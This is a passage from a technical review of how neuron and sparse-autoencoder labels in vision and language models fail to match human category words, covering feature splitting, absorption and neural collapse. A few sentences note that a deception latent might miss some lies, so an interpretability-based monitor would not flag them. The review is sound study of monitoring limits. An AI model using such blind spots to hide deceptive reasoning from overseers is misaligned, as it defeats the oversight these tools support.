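| Narrower than a listed word | 10 | 8% | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | 31% | ice and igloos as well as clean rooms |

The neuron for cradles, buses and fire escapes responded to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. If we accept these judgements, more than a fifth of the neurons had a feature that people could recognise but that had no label in the vocabulary. Whether a neuron was placed in this group or the polysemantic one depended on somebody spotting the common element. Observers may therefore have missed a coherent feature in some of the 31% and been too generous about some of the 69%.

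### When a formula only fits noise

A higher IoU is not in itself evidence that a longer formula is better. The search can always keep the short formula, so allowing more words can't lower the best score. Mu and Andreas also scored the formulas on the same images they used to find them. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how easily the search can add an irrelevant word.

Suppose that a new word covers a pixels outside the current formula, and that the neuron fires on o of them. Adding the word with OR increases the IoU whenever

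o / (a − o) > current IoU

At a current IoU of 0.057, the neuron has to fire on a little over 5% of the new word's pixels for the word to qualify. The neuron fires on 0.5% of pixels overall, so a common word is unlikely to qualify by chance. Rare words can do so more easily, and some words in Broden have as few as ten images. If the object is about the same size in all ten, the neuron only has to cover most of it in one image. The search tries all 1,105 words at every step, so rare words have many chances to qualify.

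By comparison, the best single word for another neuron in the same layer as the crop-field neuron is "fireplace", which scores 0.053. "Fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit" scores 0.058, and the ten-word formula, which adds microwaves and excludes things like wet bars and window panes, scores 0.060. The nine additional words improve the score by 0.007 and have no apparent common theme. Mu and Andreas described this neuron as responding to beds, fireplaces and other things, but "bed" does not appear in its formula.

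Longer formulas also make neurons look more specialised than they may be. With one term per neuron, 15 neurons shared the label "pool table", and only 42% of labels belonged to a single neuron, compared with 97% when formulas had three terms. Mu and Andreas see this as evidence that the neurons have distinct functions. Some surely do, but a search through tens of thousands of formulas would probably find different formulas even for two neurons that did almost the same thing.

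A better test is whether a formula predicts new behaviour. Mu and Andreas found that the neuron for water that isn't blue contributes to the label "swimming hole". When they made the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, the network's prediction changed to "grotto", as did the predictions of several other networks. Another neuron, for clean rooms, also fired on ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's prediction to "clean room", although other networks did not make this error. These hand-picked cases show that some formulas predict behaviour, but not how many do. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey that covers the method's use on language models, criticizes Mu and Andreas for not validating the method.

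A poor formula does not rule out a better one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that a beam search can miss the best formula, and proposes a search that always finds it. The formulas also describe only a neuron's strongest activations. To address this, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides each neuron's activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each.

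### Changing the vocabulary

All these methods need images that people have labelled. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, remove this need by using a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that match any word the user types. The search for formulas then works as before, with at most three words per formula and five ranges of activation per neuron.

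They first checked whether machine labels gave the same results as human ones, using the same scene-trained ResNet-18 and the same photographs. The average scores were similar. For the strongest activations, the IoU was 0.079 with machine labels and 0.070 with human labels. But the words in the formulas often differed. The two approaches shared 86% of their labels for the weakest activations but only 56% for the strongest, which are the ones researchers usually look at.

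La Rosa and Gilpin traced part of the disagreement to granularity. For example, one formula had "CD player" where the other had "video player", and the neuron probably responds to media players in general. To find such cases, they searched WordNet, a database that links English words to more general ones, for a word that covered both labels. They applied that word to the whole dataset and repeated the process until they found no more such words. They also measured how often two conflicting labels occurred in the same images.

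Granularity accounted for about a quarter of the disagreements, affecting 12% of the concepts. A more general word from WordNet could unify the labels for 4% of the concepts. For the other 8%, the labels occurred together in more than three quarters of the activating images, as with "mountain" and "hill". For a further 17% of the concepts, the labels occurred together in more than half of the images, and for 19% they did so less often or never. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute these last two groups to gaps in the vocabulary.

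The 12% measures disagreement between two sets of labels, not the share of features that are narrower or broader than their words. If both sets give a neuron the same word, the comparison counts it as agreement even when that word is too broad.

A missing word can also lead to a misleading label with no sign that anything is wrong. One neuron's formula consisted of "trade name", "brand name" and similar terms, with an IoU of 0.093. The images suggested shops and shop windows, which were not on the word list. When La Rosa and Gilpin added these terms, the formula included them and its IoU rose. Mu and Andreas, whose list included "shop window", had given that label to the neuron with the same number in a ResNet-18 trained on the same scenes. If the two networks are the same, as seems likely, the neuron's label changed from "shop window" to "trade name" only because the word list was different.

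La Rosa and Gilpin tried to explain a network trained only to tell bird species apart. No human labels were available for its photographs, so they used labelled photographs of everyday scenes. The best-matching labels included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Bau and colleagues had warned that a neuron whose concept is missing from Broden will not score well, but the method may also give such a neuron the nearest wrong word, with a score several times the usual threshold.

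When 100 people rated the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5, the everyday labels for the bird network averaged 1.51 for relevance, compared with 4.30 for labels from a list of bird species, colours and parts. A third method, which could use only the words its segmentation model had learned, often produced the label "bird" or "animal". Its labels scored highest for agreement with the images (3.83), probably because every picture showed a bird, but only 2.59 for relevance.

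### Training features to be easier to name

Some researchers change the model instead of the vocabulary. CLIP is a widely used model that learns from captioned images by giving each picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a much longer list of 55,296 numbers and allows none of them to be negative. These two changes are enough to make fewer than 1% of the numbers active for a typical input, with almost no loss of accuracy in classifying images. Naming the features is also easier because pictures and text share them, so a researcher can enter a word and see which features it activates.

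Qin and colleagues measured how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, using the original CLIP to judge similarity. The average was 0.559 for their sparser model, compared with 0.519 and 0.521 for two SAEs trained on ordinary CLIP models, and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. The improvement is modest, and narrow features score higher on this measure whether or not a suitable word exists for them. For example, a feature that fires only on terriers would score higher than one that fires on all dogs. A larger vocabulary makes a good name more likely, but some word will always be the closest match, even for a feature that no word describes.

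Features can also be too specific because a model learns them for one category at a time. Prototype networks classify an image by comparing its patches with learned examples, which often belong to a single class. Such a network might learn the red eye of a Bronzed Cowbird as a separate feature from the red eye of any other bird. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) instead describes every class with a few features from a small shared pool. In one of the paper's models, each bird species has 3 features out of 30, and the Bronzed Cowbird differs from the Shiny Cowbird only by a red-eye feature. Several species have to share this feature, so it can't be specific to one.

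This fits the earlier finding that neurons important to many scenes match words better, and the restricted model kept about 99% of the accuracy of an unrestricted one. But the feature still doesn't match "red eye" perfectly. It hardly responded to a Bronzed Cowbird whose eye was pale and hard to see, and the model could only narrow the bird down to several black species.

### Abstract words and concrete features

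Most of the words so far name things you can point to in a photograph. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, asked how CLIP recognises pictures of abstract ideas such as anger. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words that have a conventional image. An icon for "angry" might show a red face with flames. They suspected that CLIP reaches the abstract word through features for concrete things, much as people use metonymy, in which one thing stands for another associated with it.

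To find the features, they trained a transcoder for each layer. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input, using a few entries from a large dictionary. They then traced which entries contributed to the model's answer, and labelled each one with what was visible in the icons that activated it most. Features for colours and shapes contributed most throughout, while features for objects, written text and abstract ideas became relatively more important in later layers. They also added noise to the features on the strongest paths, choosing enough of them to account for half of the traced contribution. This cut the probability of the right answer about sevenfold, while the same noise on randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

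Three annotators also judged 300 of the strongest links between a concrete label and an abstract word. Where a majority agreed, 45.6% of the links were metonymic, and 74.6% had some specific connection to the word, compared with 22.9% of deliberately mismatched links. The model can thus use "angry" correctly through features for fire, red and frowning faces, although each only partly overlaps with the word. Fire, for example, also appears in icons for danger and cooking, and anger often occurs without it.

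The labelling method may make the features look tidier than they are. Ding and colleagues discarded any label for something absent from the icon, so their labels could not show when a feature that usually fires on circles also fired on an icon without one. They also took their labels from lists of what was visible in the icons, so some more abstract features may have been given concrete names. They left out words that are hard to picture, such as "truth". "Deception" may be closer to "truth" than to "angry" in how hard it is to picture, and the study does not test which features a model would use for such words.

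## Training experiments that vary the labels or the model's size

A feature may end up narrower or broader than a word because of the labels the network trained on or the number of neurons it has. Neuron counts in finished networks can't show the cause, but several groups have changed one of these factors, kept the rest of the training the same, and looked at what the network learned.

### Neural collapse

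Any effect of the labels should be easiest to see in the last layer before the output, because a classifier chooses its answer from that layer's activation. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse, which happens in this layer when training continues after the classifier has stopped making errors on its training images. The activations of all images with the same label move towards a single point, and the points for different labels spread out until every pair is equally far apart.

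If the collapse were complete, the last layer would have no features narrower than the labels. For example, a network that had learned to label both terriers and hounds "dog" would give them the same activation in that layer. Later theoretical work seemed to support this prediction by proving that collapse is the best solution in a simplified model where training can set each image's activation freely, regardless of what the image shows.

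The usual measure of collapse compares the variation within labels to the variation between them:

NC1 = (1/C) · Tr(S_W S_B⁺)

C is the number of labels, S_W is the covariance of the activations around the mean for their own label, and S_B is the covariance of the label means around the overall mean. ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which acts like division for matrices, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. NC1 is zero when collapse is complete.

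NC1 can be close to zero even when the activations still distinguish subclasses within a label. Suppose the last layer has only one neuron and there are two labels. Terriers and hounds share the first label, with activations of 10.1 and 9.9. Cars and trucks share the second, with activations of −9.9 and −10.1. The variance within each label is 0.01 and the variance between the labels is 100, so NC1 is 0.00005. A threshold at 10 still separates all the terriers from the hounds.

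### Recovering classes that the labels had merged

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for such distinctions using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into five pairs without regard to meaning, so airplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on only the five merged labels. Its last layer collapsed into five clusters, as the theory predicts, but each cluster consisted of two smaller ones, one for each original class.

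To measure how well the activations still distinguished the original classes, they first reduced the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps near neighbours together. They then used k-means to divide the images under each merged label into two groups, and trained a linear classifier to predict the resulting ten groups from the full activations. On new images, the classifier assigned more than 93% to the right original class, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. They had to know in advance that each label contained two classes, so the procedure would not show how many finer classes an unfamiliar network had kept.

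The grouping by original class appeared earlier in training than the grouping by merged label, and it was still there after 1,000 passes through the training images. Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, splitting each class at random into two labels. The network first formed ten clusters, as if it had been trained on the original labels, and later split them into twenty. Some of the ten-way grouping remained at the end. Both the labels and the similarity between images therefore shape the last layer.

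A linear classifier can recover the merged classes, so the network must represent the difference between them along one or more directions. An SAE could easily miss these directions, though, because its training loss penalizes small reconstruction errors very little. In the earlier example, ignoring the difference between terriers and hounds would add only 0.01 to the average squared error. The absence of a "terrier" latent from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network can't distinguish terriers from other dogs.

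Airplanes and dogs are also unusually easy to tell apart. Category words mostly group similar things, so Yang and colleagues ran a fairer test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 natural groups of five. The network trained on the 20 groups separated only some of the finer classes. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, but both were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs overlapped with lobsters but not with the other invertebrates in their group. When the researchers formed the 20 groups at random instead, the network separated the classes within them much better.

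The effect also depends on the network. It appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design, and its strength varied with the training settings. The experiments show only that networks can keep distinctions finer than their labels.

### Training with broader labels

The standard labels for training image classifiers are often finer than the words people prefer. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (2015) asked online workers to sort 1,860 ImageNet categories, including general ones, into basic, finer and broader levels. This produced 308 basic-level categories, of which the largest was "dog", with 147,873 images. ImageNet's usual 1,000 labels divide dogs into more than a hundred breeds, so a network trained on those labels has to learn distinctions that most people could not name.

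Basic-level labels also affect how a network generalises. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (2018) compared a network trained only on fine labels with others that also had basic-level ones. Given a single example of a category, the network trained only on fine labels had a very weak tendency to generalise to the whole basic-level category, while the others had a much stronger tendency, closer to that of people.

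In 2021, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan studied training with broader labels, such as "animal" in place of "dog". Mehta and Bonner (2026) ran a larger test of broad labels in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*. They made their labels from the activations of an existing network, often CLIP. They found the direction along which the activations for ImageNet's photographs varied most, and split the photographs in half at the median. Splitting along each further direction doubled the number of labels, up to 64. They trained hundreds of new networks, each on one of these sets of labels.

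The comparison with people used 4.7 million judgments in which participants had picked the odd one out of three pictures. These judgments give a similarity for every pair among 1,854 kinds of object. A network trained on eight labels agreed with these similarities better than the same network trained on the usual 1,000, and better than all the existing models compared, including CLIP itself. Agreement was higher for 82% of the objects. Three more modern designs also matched or exceeded their 1,000-label versions.

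Since CLIP learned from captions, the labels derived from it might have carried over some of what people wrote. Mehta and Bonner therefore also built eight labels by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Training on these labels gave slightly lower agreement with people than training on the CLIP labels, but higher agreement than training on the 1,000 standard labels. Broad labels from WordNet produced a similar trend. The choice of division still matters, because labels based on raw pixels led to a poor match with brain activity.

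A network can match human similarity judgments better without having more features that match words. In most pairs of the 1,854 objects, the two objects belong to different broad categories, so the score mainly depends on how well a network separates animals from food and vehicles. The scores for individual objects have the same limitation, because they compare each object with all the others. Training on broad labels may well have made the network worse at representing how similar animals are to one another, which would barely affect the score.

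### Changing the size of the network

The main evidence on size comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire published in October 2026. He returned to InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, the image classifier with the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. When he and others first studied it, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He now blames this on the network's design and the weak tools of the time, rather than on superposition.

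Cammarata changed a network's design in ways that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. He considers 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons in the modified network "easily interpretable". He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons remained interpretable at every size, but covered narrower categories in larger networks. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. This experiment varied the model itself, whereas using a larger SAE dictionary changes only the tool used to study the model.

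高's (2026) article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes a more extreme version of the experiment. Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Information could not bypass this layer. The ten neurons were all readable and simply broader. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If a shortage of neurons leads to superposition, the ten should have responded to unrelated things.

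This is evidence against the idea that a crowded layer always mixes unrelated features, but it is weaker evidence against superposition in general. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, only sparse features shared space, whereas curves occur somewhere in almost every photograph. A shortage of neurons might affect rare features in later layers differently.

### What "easily interpretable" measures

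Researchers rely heavily on feature visualisation, which creates an artificial image that activates a neuron strongly, to judge whether the neuron is readable. According to 高, older versions of this method tended to add dog fur and whiskers because ImageNet contains so many animals. Cammarata's team adjusted the method to follow the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppressed each neuron most.

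These improvements make it easier to see what a neuron responds to, but an interpretable neuron may not match a category word. Cammarata now regards the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. If he is right, the neuron is interpretable but matches neither "cat" nor "car". His figure of 99 to 100% therefore doesn't estimate how many neurons match words. It also reflects both a new design and better tools, so the rise from almost zero can't be attributed to either alone.

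The trend with size is more relevant to granularity, but it is hard to interpret because ImageNet's labels already distinguish several kinds of car, such as sports cars and minivans. Neurons in the last layer of a larger network might be narrower because the network has room for more detail of any kind, or because it has room for a neuron close to each training label. Training networks of different sizes on broad labels would help separate these explanations. If the larger networks still developed neurons for specific kinds of car when every car was labeled only "vehicle", the training labels could not be the reason.

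Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, treats any single readability score as a rough guide, and accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a major change to the overall picture.

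That question matters for interpreting his smaller networks. A network with one neuron for all cars might still distinguish sports cars from minivans through a combination of other neurons, or through small differences in how strongly the car neuron fires. Yang and colleagues found distinctions of this kind inside clusters that looked like single points. Capacity seems to affect how broad a category individual neurons respond to, but a broad neuron does not show that the network lacks the narrower categories. An overseer who read only the label "car" could underestimate what the network can tell apart.

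### Limits for language models

The label experiments are hard to transfer to large language models. Each photograph had one label, which researchers could make broader or finer. But writers may call the same animal "terrier", "dog" or "animal", so ordinary text trains a language model at several levels at once. Neural collapse also sets in after training error reaches zero, and a language model's error normally can't reach zero because most passages could continue in more than one way. Mehta and Bonner suggest training a language model to predict the broad category of the next word, which would be closer to their experiment.

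The evidence on size is also indirect. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in one language model have one main job, but auditing a finished model does not isolate the effect of its size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compares 23 open models across a wide range of sizes, but it measures how many neurons a model needs, not what they respond to. For each token, the test kept the most active neurons and switched off the rest, allowing the prediction loss to rise by 2.9%. This limit came from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay.

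The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model (270 million parameters) to 21.5% in the largest (27 billion). But the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the larger model has 36 times as many neurons. If growth only replaced one neuron for cars with a separate neuron for each kind of car, about the same number would fire for any particular car. The twentyfold rise suggests that something else changes too. Larger models may represent more properties of each token or spread the same properties over more neurons and layers.

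## How dictionary size changes the features found in language models

Most of what researchers know about features in large language models comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the number of latents in an SAE's dictionary affects how broad or narrow those latents are compared with words. For the same model, a small dictionary may have one latent for San Francisco while a large one has eleven narrower latents. Some differences between dictionaries reflect distinctions the model makes, while others come from the SAE's training objective.

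### From one latent to many

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of their small language model. They compared the latents for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such text. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 had many more, a pattern called feature splitting.

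Two of the three latents were easy to describe, since one fired mainly on letters and the other on digits. The third fired on base64 that encodes readable text, a category few people would have thought to look for. The researchers worked this out only after noticing that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces in a row.

At least some of this detail comes from the model. The digit latent does much less than the letter latent to promote a digit as the next token, which is correct because the model's tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into a single token. The smallest dictionary also had a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The largest had one for "the" in machine learning, which favoured "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in abstract algebra, which favoured "quotient" and "subgroup". A model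 that predicts different nouns in these subjects must represent the difference somehow, but it could do so by combining one feature for "the" with others for the subject. An SAE might still produce a separate latent for every combination.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of true features. A smaller dictionary would then be a fair summary of the model, with each latent covering a cluster of similar features, and researchers could choose the level of detail they needed. However, the latents did not form a neat tree, because some finer latents for technical writing were related to several coarser ones. This means latents had merged as well as split.

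### Concepts too rare for a latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The number of San Francisco latents grew more slowly than dictionary size because many latents in the larger dictionaries never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million latents did fire, and the number for San Francisco grew roughly in proportion to these totals.

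The larger dictionaries also had latents with no broader counterpart in the smallest one. Latents for earthquakes appeared near the San Francisco ones in the dictionaries with 4 million and 34 million latents, but the smallest dictionary had nothing related in that neighbourhood.

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts get a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave the model each concept, had it write explanations of the five most active latents, and asked a person whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. Whether a concept had a latent depended heavily on how often its name occurred in text. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. By this rule,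 a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion latents in use.

A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model can also represent something by combining broader features. Templeton and colleagues suggest that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An unusual form of deception could likewise have no latent of its own, even if the model distinguished it well from other forms.

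It is unclear whether the frequency rule describes the SAEs or Claude. The SAEs learned from text much like Claude's training data, so the same concepts were rare for both.

### A latent for "starts with S" that misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that should match a category exactly. They chose the first letter of a token as the category because it is unambiguous. They mainly studied Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs published by Google DeepMind with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

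For comparison, they trained a linear classifier, known as a probe, to recognise each letter from the model's activations. For each probe, they chose the latent whose encoder weights were closest to it in direction. The probes had a higher average F1 than these latents in every SAE.

How the latents failed depended on the SAE's L0, the average number of latents active at once. In SAEs with a low L0, the first-letter latents had high precision and low recall, so they were mostly narrower than their category. In SAEs with a high L0, they had low precision and high recall, so they were mostly broader. A researcher can therefore change whether a latent is narrower or broader than a human category by adjusting the SAE's sparsity, without changing the model.

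In one layer 3 SAE, latent 6510 fired on most tokens beginning with S and had an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. That is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

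Chanin and colleagues then switched off the active latents one at a time and asked the model for the first letter of "short". Switching off latent 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, while switching off any of the others had little effect. Switching off only the part of latent 1085 that did not point along the probe's direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore using "starts with S" for this word, but the SAE had stored that information in its latent for "short", so in this case the mismatch between the latent and the category came from the SAE.

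They call this feature absorption, and it is harder to notice than ordinary splitting. In another SAE, "starts with L" had split into one latent for uppercase and one for lowercase, and combining the two recovers the whole category. The exceptions to latent 6510 follow no such rule, and looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly doesn't reveal them, because those inputs all start with S.

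To estimate how common absorption is, the researchers looked at tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents activated. They counted such a token as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), puts the highest average rates at about 0.35.

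The survey also notes that these rates depend on three hand-set thresholds and a single spelling task, with no estimate of false positives. Chanin and colleagues had already reported that a fairly wide range of thresholds gives similar results. They expect the true rate to be higher, because their count leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed information or the main latent still fires weakly. How often absorption affects a concept like deception is unknown. First letters are unusual because almost every common word could have its own latent, and the general first-letter latent could then stop firing on that word.

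### Why absorption lowers the training loss

A small example shows why an SAE would leave out "short". Suppose a parent feature, such as "starts with S", occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with a child feature, such as "short", in another 10%. The child never occurs without the parent. Both features have a value of 1 when present, and their directions, p and q, are perpendicular unit vectors.

If the SAE has one latent for each feature, one latent fires in the first case and both fire in the second. The expected sparsity penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

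0.2 · 1 + 0.1 · (1 + 1) = 0.40

Now suppose that the second latent takes over the parent's direction as well and points along p + q. A latent's direction must have a length of one, so it is (p + q)/√2, and the latent has to fire at √2 to rebuild p + q. The parent latent is silent on these inputs. The expected penalty becomes

0.2 · 1 + 0.1 · √2 ≈ 0.34

Both arrangements rebuild every activation perfectly, so the second has the lower loss. The parent latent still has perfect precision, but it now fires on only 20% of inputs, while the parent feature is present in 30%, so its recall falls from 1 to 0.67. The encoder can do this by measuring the activation along p − q, which gives 1 for the parent alone and 0 when the child is also present.

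Training can also reach this arrangement gradually. Let the child latent take over a share δ of the parent's direction. When both features are present, the penalty is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length of the latents' directions, and under their assumptions the final penalty in this example would be 0.30. As Shi and colleagues observe, none of this requires superposition. The example has two perpendicular features and a latent for each, and absorption still pays.

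It also suggests why larger dictionaries have more absorption, since each additional child with its own latent can take more cases away from the parent. If the parent feature is present in 50% of inputs and three such children are each present in a separate 10%, the parent latent would fire on only the remaining 20%, a recall of 0.4. It would then cover the words beginning with S that are too rare to have their own latents, an unnamed category narrower than "starts with S".

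Chanin and colleagues confirmed the basic effect by training SAEs on artificial data with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction. If the parent's strength varied, the parent latent fired at 0.22 when both features had a value of 1, and not at all when the parent's value was 0.75. If the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Even a partial overlap between two concepts can thus weaken a latent. A "deception" latent might respond weakly to a common kind of lie that had its own latent, and a monitor with a high firing threshold would miss that lie.

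Dictionaries that are too small have the opposite problem, which Shi and colleagues call hedging in their survey. Suppose the SAE in the example has only one latent and no sparsity penalty. If the latent points along p, the expected squared error is 0.10, all from inputs where the reconstruction omits the child. If it tilts 22.5 degrees towards q, the error falls to 0.059. The best single latent therefore blends the two features, mostly parent with some child, even though the model keeps them perfectly separate.

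### Latents that combine several concepts

Absorption requires one concept to be part of another, or nearly so, but an SAE with enough latents can also reduce its penalty by combining independent concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. If each colour and each shape has its own latent, the dictionary needs six latents, and two of them fire for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only the "blue square" latent fires. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, the penalty for each input falls from 2 to √2, as in the absorption example. Each of the nine latents is narrower than "blue" or "square", although the features in the model match those words.

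Leask and colleagues tested how far real dictionaries behave like this. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Their first method, called stitching, adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures how well the combination reconstructs the model's activations. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented the same thing, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

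Most of the latents that helped had directions with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on the tokens where this latent fired than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary therefore lacked some of the larger one's features, rather than just representing them more coarsely.

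Some of the remaining latents closely resembled more than one latent in the smaller dictionary, which suggested that they were combinations. To decompose them, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the directions of another SAE's latents. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one large dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The components of the rugby latent included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Those of the latent for the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

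When Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of these parts and five possible latents, it picked the right latent 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. They conclude that no dictionary size is canonical, meaning that none gives a unique and complete list of indivisible units. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

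The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones contain compounds. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists may lie in the rest. Shi and colleagues add that it uses only the stored directions and doesn't test whether the parts are active when the latent fires or what changing them does. Bricken and colleagues had also suggested that similar latents have similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's predictions. A model could have a single feature for Einstein whose direction is close to "scientist" because both make words like "physics" more likely, and the meta-SAE would still divide that feature into parts.

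### What an ideal dictionary looks like

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows that splitting and absorption are properties of the best solutions, rather than accidents of training that better optimisation might remove. He studies the usual SAE objective but, instead of relying on an encoder, gives each input the latent values that minimise the loss. He then asks what must be true of a dictionary that no small change can improve.

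One condition is that a latent cannot fire only when another one does, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. A "Labrador" latent and a "dog" latent therefore cannot both cover their whole categories, because every Labrador is a dog. An SAE can satisfy the condition by replacing "dog" with a separate latent for each breed, which is splitting. It can also keep a "dog" latent that does not fire on Labradors, which is absorption. Both make the latents mutually exclusive. Dorrell describes absorption as another form of splitting, in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others".

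Many ordinary words are nested in this way, so an ideal dictionary of this kind cannot have a complete latent for every word. Dorrell says that, for the same reason, splitting probably does not show that networks fail to represent hierarchies.

His analysis also contradicts the conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would reveal the true features. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on an input, a new latent that points straight at the input's activation could replace them at a lower penalty. With enough latents, splitting would therefore continue until every distinct direction in the data, measured from the SAE's learned offset, had its own latent, except for inputs so close to the offset that the gain in accuracy would not outweigh the penalty.

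Feature splitting can have little to do with the model, as shown by an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that Shi and colleagues describe in their survey. The artificial data formed two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with no finer structure in either cloud. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents still achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, across a wide range of sparsity settings. So if an SAE splits a latent for "dog" into twenty, that alone does not show that the model represents twenty kinds of dog. Researchers also need to see that the narrower latents do different things in the model, as the latents for digits in base64 did.

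Dorrell tested his condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 of its more active latents, which form about 14 million pairs, he found no violations on the kind of web text the SAE was trained on. This test is fairly lenient, since a pair that is almost always nested can pass if the narrower latent sometimes fires strongly without the broader one. He did find violations when he ran the same SAE on French, German or computer code. One latent fired on French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia it fired very widely, including every time a latent for words meaning "as" or "like" did. A latent that is narrow in familiar text can therefore become very broad in unfamiliar text while keeping the same label.

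### Other designs and repeated training

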